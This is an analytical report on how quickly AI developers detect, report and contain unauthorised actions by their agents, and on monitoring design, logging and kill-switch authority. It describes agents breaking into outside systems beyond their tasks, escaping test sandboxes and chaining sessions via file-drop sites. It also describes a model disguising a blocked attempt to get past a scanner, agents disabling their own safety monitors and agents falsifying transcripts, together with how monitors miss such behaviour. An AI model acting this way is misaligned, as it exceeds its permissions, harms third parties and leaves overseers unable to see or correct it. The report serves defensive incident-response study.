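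In the German wiki incident, time was lost at the decision stage. OpenAI's agents took over the dormant wiki in the spring of 2026, and company officials knew about it but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting carried by the broadcaster CNA. The public learned of it from Reuters in early September. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

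That explanation is partly reasonable, because few people depend on a dormant wiki and a company that announced every odd action would make the important warnings easy to miss. But the wiki's owner was affected, and a resemblance to earlier behaviour suggests that the earlier response hadn't worked. OpenAI later promised criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach.

Outsiders have found other cases. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, found traces of agents on US government sites. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them publicly, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. In such cases, the operator may have the best data and still disclose the incident only after others do.

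### Two faster responses

Around the end of September 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a New South Wales government system. By then the company was monitoring its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. KBC reports that Kwon told the Sydney hearing this monitoring had allowed OpenAI to alert the state government within 48 hours. In that account, he didn't say whether the 48 hours began with the hack or its discovery. If they began with the hack, the wait had fallen from 84 days to two in a little over three months.

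That improvement probably came about because the alarm removed most of the detection delay and because, after the public anger over Medicare, nobody at OpenAI could have thought it wise to hold back a notice to an Australian government.

The other example, from 2025, involved people misusing a public product. Anthropic attributes the campaign, which it calls GTG-1002, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that it detected suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

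Anthropic investigated, blocked accounts and issued warnings at the same time, whereas OpenAI delayed warning Australia until it had investigated. Taking these steps together is easier against a human adversary, because espionage is clearly an incident. Security teams also have long experience banning accounts, while a strange result from an internal test may at first look like a research problem. Even so, Anthropic's account doesn't establish how long the campaign had been running when the company noticed it, and the attackers succeeded against a small number of targets.

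### The delays compared

The table uses the dates above. "Not known" means that the accounts cited here do not give the date needed.

| Incident | Detection delay | Decision delay | Notification delay | Uptake delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 55 days | at most 29 days | 29 days | 4 days until repairs |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | under 6 hours from the alert of 19 July to stopping the tests | under a day | none, as Hugging Face had already acted |
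| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | not known | 9 days | 1 day until a meeting |
| Anthropic's three breached organisations | at most 3 to 4 months | not known | not known | not known |
| Google's May breach | at most about 4 months | not known | not known | not known |
| German wiki | not known | not known; OpenAI decided against disclosure | no notice before the press report | not known |
| New South Wales | at most 2 days, if counted from the hack | not known | at most 2 days | not known |
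| GTG-1002 | not known | within about 10 days | within about 10 days | not known |

Detection took most of the time in the two cases with complete dates and a long wait. It took 65 per cent of the 84 days in the Medicare case and 89 per cent of the 81 days in Philadelphia. If OpenAI had emailed Services Australia on the day it wrote up the incident, the agency would still have waited 55 days.

For the first 32 of those 55 days, OpenAI had not begun the review that would find the Medicare breach. On 20 July, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and the review that followed took up to 23 more days to find the breach. The length of the delay therefore depended mostly on when an unrelated incident came to light.

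The nine-day figure for Hugging Face, by contrast, understates the delay, because it runs from the attack to its discovery and leaves out what staff already knew. The team saw the message board around 26 May, and the first steps to stop the tests came about 54 days later, on 19 July.

The two OpenAI cases therefore involved similar delays for different reasons. Better detection would have shortened the first delay. To shorten the second, OpenAI needed a rule that unauthorised communication between agents stops a test, and someone with the authority to enforce it.

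Slow recipients caused far less of the delay in these cases. Services Australia's four days were minor next to OpenAI's 84, though the agency's daily inbox check attracted a lot of attention. Recipients would account for a larger share if operators became faster. If notice came after two days, as in New South Wales, another four days before repairs would be two-thirds of the total delay.

### Could the Medicare breach have given warning?

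The agent entered the Medicare portal 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had reviewed that run promptly, it might have seen what its agents could do and tightened its tests in time.

In both incidents, internal agents without the usual safeguards met an obstacle and broke into someone else's system to continue their task. A breach of a foreign government's website would have been harder to dismiss than odd traffic inside a test network. It would have concerned lawyers and executives, who could have ordered a wider halt than an on-call responder could.

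A wider halt would probably have worked. After 20 July, OpenAI initially denied outbound network access to research runs in the affected environment and removed the server that agents had used to reach the internet. Taking the same measures in late June would very likely have blocked the route to Hugging Face, at least for a while.

However, the actual review took up to 23 days to find the Medicare breach, so a review of the same speed that began on 18 June could have taken until 11 July, the day the attack started. Searching one day's runs would be much quicker than searching months of them, but OpenAI would have had to check every day's runs routinely. OpenAI says its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than research runs.

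One more warning also probably would not have changed the decision. OpenAI had more relevant warnings from the test environment on 27 June and 5 July, and it resumed the tests anyway. Staff could have treated the Medicare breach as a fault in one research task and fixed the access for that task without changing the hacking tests.

The counterfactual also assumes that OpenAI would have had a reason to go through its old runs. It did so because of the Hugging Face attack, and without the attack it might have found the Medicare breach much later or not at all.

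A prompt review of the Medicare run would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack by itself, but it might have if the same person had also seen the alert of 27 June. The observation of late May was a better opportunity. It came about 23 days before the Medicare access and 46 days before the attack, and using it required no search through old data. Acting on it would have had a good chance of preventing the attack. Whether this would also have protected the Medicare portal is less clear, since that agent was doing a different kind of task.

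### What the known cases leave out

The few incidents with good dates are a small and unusual sample, drawn only from those that somebody discovered and made public. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents during training or testing, according to TechRadar. The TechRadar article puts the likely number at more than 80, based on its writer's own count. METR had earlier documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations worldwide and lets them decide whether it names them publicly, Information Age reports.

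The sample biases estimates of detection delay in two opposite directions. A retrospective review looks for old incidents, so the delays it reveals are long. OpenAI is now checking tests back to November 2025, and any breach it finds from that month will have gone undetected for almost a year. Incidents that nobody has found are missing from the sample, and their detection delay is still growing. An average of the known cases would therefore be a poor estimate of the typical delay.

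A review that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none. That is reassuring about Australia, provided the search could detect such a breach. It made this statement just over a week after discovering the Philadelphia tip, which had sat unnoticed in its own data since July.

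Most of the incidents also happened in training or testing, where developers switch safeguards off. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the review system it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it tested. Agents in ordinary use may therefore cause fewer such incidents, and operators may catch them sooner. But customers' agents have access to real accounts and data, and their operators rarely have a security team as large as OpenAI's.

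The harm was small in most cases. The Medicare agent obtained aggregate statistics and file names. At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets related to the tests (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

These delays caused little damage, largely because the agents were looking for test answers and statistics and had little use for anything else they could reach. The companies responded too slowly to deserve credit for this. An agent working for a criminal could have done far more damage with the same access and the same 55 days.

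## Why does collected data go unread?

OpenAI had stored the evidence of the Medicare break-in for 55 days before its security team recognised it. Delays like this can happen because harmful runs are rare, so even a good monitor raises far more false alerts than real ones, and somebody has to check them all.

### One million runs a day

Suppose an operator's agents complete one million runs a day, and ten of these are harmful. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It raises nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones each day.

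If a person needs ten minutes to check an alert, a day's 1,009 alerts take about 168 hours. One reviewer can check 48 in an eight-hour shift, so the operator needs about 21 reviewers. With 15, the team checks 720 alerts a day and the backlog grows by 289. After 30 days, 8,670 alerts are waiting, and a team that works through them in order will reach a new one about 12 days after it arrives (8,670/720).

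The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Alerts a day | Reviewers needed | Harmful runs a day without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,009 | 21 | 1 |
| The monitor catches 99 per cent | 1,010 | 21 | 0.1 |
| It wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent | 109 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Each check takes 20 minutes | 1,009 | 42 | 1 |
| Runs of both kinds double | 2,018 | 42 | 2 |

Catching more of the harmful runs adds almost no work for reviewers. False alarms make up most of the review queue, and cutting them tenfold would reduce the number of reviewers needed by about 19. The easiest way to cut them is to raise the monitor's alert threshold, but the monitor then usually misses more harmful runs. If it caught seven a day instead of nine, three would go unflagged.

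The team of 15 could instead read the newest alerts first. It would see some of them within minutes but never read the other 289, which on average include two or three of the nine real alerts. Sorting by severity works better if the monitor can judge severity.

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, so each reviewer finds a harmful run about every two working days. After a hundred false alarms, a reviewer can easily dismiss the next alert too quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout and that they routinely miss critical signals. They add that checking an agent's work can take specialist knowledge. When a bank's agent turns down a customer, for example, the reviewer has to decide whether that was a defensible judgement or discrimination.

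Reading an alert also doesn't guarantee a good decision. OpenAI's on-call staff read the 27 June alert and let the tests continue.

### Scattered and incomplete records

Ten minutes per alert is realistic only if the reviewer can see what the agent was supposed to do, what it did and what it had permission to use. Two projects at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggest that reviewers often lack this information.

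Rao and colleagues gathered their evidence at three online workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal staff, 26 invited outside experts and 157 participants from a wider consortium. They took notes instead of recording the sessions. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme and also sorted excerpts from 87 papers. NIST published the result in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It is a good list of the problems practitioners mention, but it doesn't measure how common each one is. The literature search ended in June 2025, before any of the incidents dated above.

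Participants described logs spread across many systems and companies. One said the plan was unclear once a monitor detected an anomaly, and another asked who could act on a finding. Participants also lacked reliable examples of correct and incorrect behaviour to check their systems against. Without them, an operator can't work out its false alarm rate and so can't tell how many reviewers it needs.

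NIST held a larger workshop on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia, standards bodies and civil society. NIST's *AI Incident Management* slides list presentations, a panel on roles and responsibilities for AI agents, and breakout sessions. NIST summarised the discussions in Internal Report 8621, which collects informed opinion, as the earlier report did, but focuses on incidents.

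According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, participants warned that ordinary security tools may not detect unauthorised actions by agents. These tools monitor networks, devices and user accounts. An agent that misuses a password it found can look like a legitimate user in all three kinds of data, so participants also wanted records of the agent's reasoning and execution.

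Participants also pointed out that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may each control part of the technical record. They recommended contracts that include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments on evidence. A customer can negotiate these terms fairly easily before it buys a service, but has little leverage after an incident. Even a willing vendor may face legal limits on what it can share. A paper cited by Rao and colleagues notes that activity logs can contain personal data, which the vendor can't share without consent.

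MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that NIST plans to update its guidance on incident response and may update its guidance on logs, but that the agency has set no deadlines.

#### Keeping everything did not work

After several US federal agencies lacked the logs they needed to investigate major hacks such as SolarWinds, a 2021 White House memo told agencies to expand their logging. The White House budget office replaced that memo in May 2026. The office had concluded that storing vast quantities of data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026).

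The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed in August with a guide to logging. CISA warns that a fully connected log source can still be useless if its data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). Summaries can also prove inadequate once an analyst starts to investigate. The guide covers computer logs in general, but these faults are probably worse for agents. If the timestamps are wrong, for instance, an investigator can't tell whether an agent acted before or after it read a warning.

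An engineer can often fill a gap in an ordinary program's log by running the program again, but an agent may behave differently the second time. If an agent misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs, an investigator needs 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once (1 − 0.98^149). The websites and files the agent used may also have changed by then, so the explanation may be lost for good if nobody recorded what happened.

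### When each step looks harmless

Some harmful runs contain no single step that a reviewer would object to. In its July 2026 account of a long-running model, OpenAI describes how the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security scanner blocked one attempt, the model disguised part of the next so the scanner wouldn't recognise it. Many safety controls only check whether each action is allowed. OpenAI concluded that a monitor must also assess what outcome the whole sequence is working toward, and built one that follows the run as it develops.

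When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases under this monitor, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. It published no catch rate, and it acknowledges that a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour.

The severity rating also seems too lenient. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing environments. In another, it ran a command to kill every process it could on its machine, which failed only because the command timed out. Neither did much damage, but a security team would want to hear about both.

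OpenAI deliberately made the first version of these safeguards conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often. This involves the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as the worked example, but here a false alarm also stops someone's work.

Monitoring whole sequences requires much more reading. If a monitor rereads the sequence from the beginning after each of 200 steps, it reads 20,100 steps in total (1 + 2 + … + 200) instead of 200. Checking after every tenth step reduces this to 2,100, but the agent can then take up to nine more steps before the next check. A monitor can also keep a running summary, which requires less reading, but the summary may leave out a detail that later matters.

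### The cost of monitoring in real time

Live monitoring uses computing power that an operator could otherwise sell or use for research. OpenAI now monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra in its products, at "significant compute cost" according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Rao and colleagues heard that vendors have no reason to build monitoring until customers want it. A supplier whose database an agent enters is usually not the vendor's customer, so it has no say in whether the vendor builds monitoring.

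The computation needed for monitoring can fall quickly, however. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect policy violations in its models' output. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. An operator could monitor agents in the same way, although a forbidden answer is probably easier to recognise than a forbidden plan.

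The resource-intensive check receives only the runs that the lighter check flags, so it can't catch harmful runs that the lighter check misses. If each catches 95 per cent of the harmful runs it receives, together they catch about 90 per cent.

Srikumar and Nguyen also mention sampling, which network engineers use when there is too much traffic to log. Sampling is good for measuring common behaviour but very bad at catching rare harm. If the operator in the worked example examined one run in 1,000, it would find a harmful one about every 100 days. Their other proposal, to monitor agents more heavily where the stakes are higher, is much better. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less attention than one that checks loan applications, and the operator can make that distinction without knowing in advance which runs will go wrong. But the operator must know what each agent can access,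 since a note-taking agent that can access the payroll system needs closer monitoring.

### OpenAI's 50 petabytes

Reviewing old data is also expensive. The review in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach costs more than $500,000 a day. It covers about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. One person reading without a break would need about 66 million years to read that much English text, according to Sada El-Balad's *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها*, an Arabic news report that draws on the Guardian and OpenAI's own post.

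OpenAI is reviewing the records month by month for runs in which a model reached or changed a website, or handled passwords and other credentials. AI flags material for people to examine, chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane said in remarks reported by The Straits Times. OpenAI expects the work to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*.

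The review shows that a company can find serious incidents in a huge archive after the fact, although a notice from OpenAI doesn't necessarily mean that an agent got into a system or saw private information. But few companies could pay for such a search, and even OpenAI began its own only after a public incident.

Outsiders also can't judge how much the search misses. Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs wouldn't help much. In the worked example, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of containing a missed harmful run. OpenAI could instead hide known harmful runs in the archive and count how many the AI flags, but that works only for kinds of harm somebody has already thought of.

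### How good is AI at reviewing agents?

AI review could greatly reduce the backlog in the worked example. Suppose a second model reviews the 1,009 alerts, dismisses 90 per cent of the false ones and keeps 95 per cent of the real ones. About 109 alerts remain, few enough for three people to review. But the second model also dismisses about one real alert every two days, and the monitor already misses one harmful run a day.

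Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers are getting better. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) at OpenAI had models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and judge whether the assistant had done something wrong. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 beat the older o3 and o1 on a score combining finding real problems with avoiding false alarms, mainly because it found more of the problems. Its severity ratings were also closer to the experts'.

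The test set contained a larger share of bad conversations than real traffic does, which makes any monitor look better. If half of all runs were harmful, 99.9 per cent of the alerts from the monitor in the worked example would be real. At ten harmful runs in a million, the figure for the same monitor is 0.9 per cent. An operator should therefore ask how many false alerts a monitor raises per million ordinary runs.

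Sheahan's method also relies on a user who reacts. An agent working overnight may have no user present to react, and the owner of a database it breaks into isn't part of the conversation.

Results from OpenAI's newer monitoring system apply more directly to agents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how it works. Probes check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript and decide whether to involve a person. In a replay of the Hugging Face activity, the system alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment.

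OpenAI already knew about that attack when it ran the replay, so an incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing the alert three minutes later. The response time was excellent, but this is a single case, and it doesn't show how many false alerts the responders handle on an ordinary day.

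#### Monitors with the same blind spots

A second AI monitor adds much less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful runs. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of harmful runs get past both, or one run every ten days in the worked example. If they miss the same runs, one harmful run still gets through every day.

Models from the same developer may well share blind spots, since their training overlaps. A reviewer model may also accept an agent's excuse because it would have reasoned the same way. An operator can reduce this risk by using a reviewer model from another company or, better, by adding checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as a network log of the addresses the agent contacted.

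Agents may also become harder to read. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to do so in tests. These findings don't show that Astra hides anything in normal use, but they make an encouraging result harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Either better behaviour or less revealing reasoning would lower the count. Better behaviour is the likelier explanation because OpenAI's alignment tests found Astra less likely to break security and safety restrictions, but the flag count alone can't distinguish between the two.

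### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had switched off or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company didn't yet know whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

An operator can protect its records before settling that question. It can have the tools or the network, rather than the agent, write the log, and send a copy to storage that the agent can add to but not edit or delete. The agent also shouldn't have permission to change the monitor, even when its task involves nearby code. Without these precautions, an investigator has to rely on the agent's own version of what happened, and METR has already found small falsifications in agents' transcripts.

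Protected storage doesn't help if the agent switches off the monitor before any records reach storage. The operator therefore also needs an alert for when records stop arriving, so that the run stops or a person looks at it. According to Help Net Security, CISA's guide treats logging systems as critical to security and includes a check on whether an organisation can detect that its logging has degraded.

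CISA also advises agencies to treat AI output as derived data and to keep it linked to the original record. If a reviewer model labels a run harmless and the operator keeps only the label, nobody can check the label later or review the run again with a better monitor.

### Is this surveillance?

One objection to more monitoring is that it means more surveillance of users, and removing their names from the logs may not be enough to protect them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help a third party identify its user.

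Operators can partly address this by collecting less. To investigate the borrowed password, the software firm needed to know which accounts the agent had used, which systems it had contacted and what it had permission to do. It didn't need every document the agent had read. Collecting less would also leave reviewers with less irrelevant material, and irrelevant material was a large part of the federal agencies' trouble. But some misbehaviour is visible only in the content. A log of connections would show that the hiring agent opened 400 applications, but not that it treated some applicants unfairly.

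Tiered access helps with content the operator needs to keep. A program could check every run, a reviewer could see only the flagged steps, and opening the whole session could require a second person's approval and be logged. But users still have to trust the operator to follow these rules, and a government with a court order may not be bound by them.

Deleting data sooner gives stronger protection against misuse, but it can destroy evidence of problems that are found late. If OpenAI and Anthropic had deleted their records after 30 days, they would have lost the evidence of the Medicare breach and the false police tip before finding either. Under the US federal baseline, logs stay searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, which would have been long enough to cover both incidents. A reasonable compromise is to keep records of actions for about that long, delete the content of ordinary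 conversations much sooner, and hold flagged runs until someone has reviewed them.

OpenAI already makes a narrow exception of this kind. It normally stores nothing for some business customers, but *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting. An exception for suspicious agent behaviour would be much harder to keep narrow, because "suspicious" is a much vaguer category.

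The privacy objection is much weaker for developers' internal tests, which involve no outside user. The Medicare breach, the Hugging Face attack and the false police tip all happened during such tests. User privacy is not a good reason to leave their logs unread, though access also needs limits because the logs may contain other people's data that an agent has taken.

Ordinary users' privacy depends heavily on the false alarm rate. In the worked example, reviewers who kept up with every alert would open about 1,000 harmless sessions a day to find nine harmful ones. Reducing false alarms tenfold would keep about 900 of those harmless sessions from being opened, and the operator would need far fewer reviewers.

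## How quickly can an agent be stopped, and by whom?

In the invented password case, the analyst was sure of the problem by 10:10, but the agent kept working until 13:10 because only the head of engineering could stop it. A program could have held the agent's next action seconds after the alert at 02:11. But if an operator has a million runs a day, a program that stopped every flagged run would also interrupt about 1,000 harmless ones. The operator therefore has to decide which stops a program may make by itself and which need a person.

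### From a held action to a restored system

Stopping an agent can mean delaying one command or spending days on repairs. In the password case, full containment would involve seven steps:

1. Hold the next action. A program between the agent and its tools refuses to pass on the next command. The run stays intact, so the agent can continue if the alarm was false.
2. End the run. The operator terminates the process, and any unsaved work is lost.
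3. Revoke the credentials. The firm cancels the agent's own passwords and access tokens (digital keys that let software into an account) and asks the supplier to change the borrowed password.
4. Cut network access, in case something is still running.
5. Find copies and dependent tasks, such as helper agents, scheduled jobs and half-finished handovers.
6. Restore what the agent changed. The firm deletes the copied records, reverses the agent's edits and rebuilds its environment from a clean version.
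7. Keep the evidence, including the logs, the agent's written reasoning and the commands that the controls rejected.

The firm should save the evidence before rebuilding the environment, because rebuilding can destroy it. A hold gives staff time to copy everything before they end the run.

Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's unfinished work by whether it can be undone. A draft can be undone quickly, but a payment already in processing takes longer. If the agent shares an access token with other programs, cancelling the token stops those programs too, and nobody may know which permissions belonged to the agent. The article recommends giving each agent short-lived credentials for a single action, so that there is little to revoke.

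Isolating a computer is a standard response to an ordinary intrusion, but an agent may be acting through a dozen accounts at other companies. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in NIST's May workshop warned that cutting off one machine may not be enough and proposed containment based on the agent's permissions, so that it loses access everywhere at once.

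The agents in the Hugging Face attack used public text-sharing and file-drop sites to pass information from one short-lived session to the next, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Ending a single session would have done little to stop the attack, because the next one could pick up where it had left off.

A queued network change may still execute after the visible agent has stopped, as Tsipursky points out in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. He proposes that every delegated task inherit the limits of the agent that created it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that telling an agent to stop is unreliable if its tools still work. The operator should disable the tools in the software that connects them to the model.

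### A program, an on-call responder or an executive

The times below are rough estimates based on the real and invented cases.

| Who stops the agent | Time | Typical error | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | Seconds to minutes | It interrupts harmless runs and misses problems that nobody anticipated | Holding actions and ending single runs |
| An on-call responder | Minutes to hours | The responder misreads an ambiguous signal | Ending groups of runs, revoking credentials |
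| A senior manager | Hours to days | The manager waits for more certainty | Halting a product, a test series or a training programme |

The agents at Hugging Face took about 160 actions an hour. At that rate, agents would take about 48 actions in the 18 minutes before a person at OpenAI began reviewing the September alert, and about 880 in the five and a half hours that OpenAI's responders needed on 19 July. Participants in the NIST workshop worried that agent failures could unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

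Senior approval makes sense when the stop itself could do serious damage, for example by shutting down a service that customers depend on. However, it may be unclear whose approval counts. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that when a company uses an agent built into a vendor's software, either the vendor or the company's chief information officer might have the authority to switch it off. The vendor and the company should settle this in their contract, because a responder can't negotiate it during an incident.

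Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. That seems a sensible minimum, but OpenAI presumably had this ability on 27 June, when its responders advised that the test could continue.

### How fast can a program respond?

*AIR* tested whether an agent can detect, contain and repair its own incidents. A developer writes rules in plain English. One rule, which applies whenever the agent runs Python code, describes an incident (the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder) and a response (delete the copy and check that no other sensitive file is exposed).

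After each step that uses the named tool, the agent checks whether the incident has occurred. If it has, the agent carries out the response and abandons its task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans before they run.

The experiment used GPT-5 in three kinds of agent. A coding agent received 30 risky tasks in each of 25 categories, an agent handling household objects in a simulation received 25 in each of ten, and a web-browsing agent received 30 in each of seven. The agents often refused or failed, so the results include only the tasks in which they caused an incident. The success rates below come from adding up the paper's category results.

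| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Recurrence blocked | Check | Response | Writing a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 96% | All 122 that were repairable | 94% | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Household | 143 | 100% | 94% | 97% | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94.0 s |
| Browser | 47 | 94% | 91% | 91% | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36.3 s |

These are good results, but the rules came from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so they already targeted the risks being tested. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection fell to 85 per cent for the coding agent and 89 per cent for the browser agent.

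The more serious limitation is that the check runs after the action. Of the 567 coding incidents, 445 were irreversible, such as posting a sensitive file online. Even a response within seconds is too late for these, and only the new rule helps, because it may prevent the next one.

The system raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 3.5 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/85), at 95 per cent confidence). The checks made safe household tasks take 44 per cent longer and safe browser tasks 40 per cent longer. *AIR* suggests running a lightweight filter first or using a smaller model alongside the agent.

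The design also depends on the agent to judge and repair its own actions. That may work for an honest mistake, but it's a poor safeguard against an agent that weakens its monitor, as OpenAI's agents did during internal coding work. The operator would need a separate program that can stop the agent without its cooperation.

The seven-second check shouldn't be compared with the 55 days that the Medicare breach went undetected. In the experiment, timing starts when a tool call triggers a rule written for that kind of incident, whereas the 55 days began with the break-in and included weeks when nobody was looking for it. The response times also don't include finding the person in charge, tracing other agents or warning the affected party. *AIR* cautions that its timings aren't comparable with security metrics such as dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes unnoticed. A company that installed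 the system could still need weeks to notice an incident that none of its rules described.

### Which agents need the fastest stop?

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, proposes matching monitoring to the risk, since monitoring costs money and can interrupt useful work. Its paper *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated monitors that either halt an agent or call in a person. How reliable the monitors need to be depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, whether people can reverse them, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design allows it to do.

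By these criteria, an agent that transfers money, chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs especially reliable monitoring. Sending an email can be low-stakes, but it cannot be undone, so a check afterwards is too late to stop it. The proposal therefore calls for layered checks before an action, during it and across several steps.

This is a better basis for deciding who may stop an agent than how intelligent the model seems. But an agent can gain access during a task, as one did in the password case, and the operator should then move it into a higher risk class at once.

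The Partnership on AI lists work in a test environment as an example of reversible activity, but this is true only while the environment contains the agent. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in a test environment when they attacked Hugging Face. A developer should hesitate to relax its monitoring on the grounds that a test is isolated, particularly if the test measures hacking skills.

### What does a false stop cost?

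Suppose a harmful run does $1,000 of damage an hour and a person needs three hours to stop it. For the operator with nine real and about 1,000 false alerts a day, automatic stops would then prevent $27,000 of damage a day (9 × 3 × $1,000).

If each false stop ends a run and wastes $50 of work, false stops cost $50,000 a day, and the operator would do better to wait for a person. If the program only holds the next action and each false hold costs $5, false holds cost $5,000 a day, and automatic holds are clearly worthwhile.

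An automatic stop is worthwhile if the probability that the alert is real exceeds C/(C + H), where C is the cost of a false stop and H is the harm that a justified stop prevents. If H is $3,000, the threshold is 1.6 per cent for ending the run and 0.17 per cent for a hold. In the example, 0.9 per cent of alerts are real, which is enough to justify a hold but not ending the run.

A rare disaster can raise the average sharply. If one harmful run in 1,000 would cause an extra $10 million of damage, H rises to $13,000 and the threshold for ending the run falls to 0.38 per cent. The operator should then end flagged runs automatically, even though more than 99 per cent of the alerts are false.

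RockCyber, a consultancy, says that fully automated remediation needs confidence of about 99 per cent to avoid disabling critical assets by mistake. This formula gives that threshold if a mistaken stop does 99 times as much harm as a correct one prevents. That could be true of switching off a model that a whole business runs on, but the threshold is far too strict for pausing one coding agent overnight.

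Holding a run causes little disruption only if somebody clears it quickly. If the review team is overloaded, a held run could wait for days, which would be almost as disruptive as ending it. Users may also start working around controls that stop agents too readily, the security company Check Point warns, according to ETN's Finnish report *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*. If staff exempted a fifth of the runs from monitoring, the operator would probably miss about two of its nine real alerts a day.

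Check Point suggests steering the agent instead. A program compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous ones and offers a safe alternative. In the company's research trials, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without protection. Check Point sells security products and hasn't shown the same result in a commercial one. Steering could also fail with a persistent agent, since OpenAI's long-running model disguised its next attempt after a scanner blocked the first. A sensible operator would steer after one blocked action and end the run after several.

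### Rules fixed in advance

An operator can do most of this reasoning before anything goes wrong. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends drawing up a containment decision tree beforehand that covers what staff can isolate without breaking the service and the consequences of doing nothing. He argues that teams respond well because of this preparation rather than speed.

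The software firm in the password case might adopt rules like these:

| Signal | Automatic action | Who may override it | What staff must show before restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a credential that isn't on its list | Hold the action | The on-call analyst | The agent has permission, or the credential no longer works |
| The agent reaches the internet against its rules | End the run and cut network access | The head of security | The route is closed, and a replay of the run fails to get out |
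| Agents communicate over an unapproved channel | Pause all similar agents | The head of security | Staff know what the agents used the channel for, and a monitor now detects it |
| A monitor stops reporting | Hold every run it covers | The on-call engineer | The monitor flags a planted test case |

Under the first rule, the agent would have paused at 02:11. It had copied some records by then, so ideally the firm would check each credential before the agent could use it.

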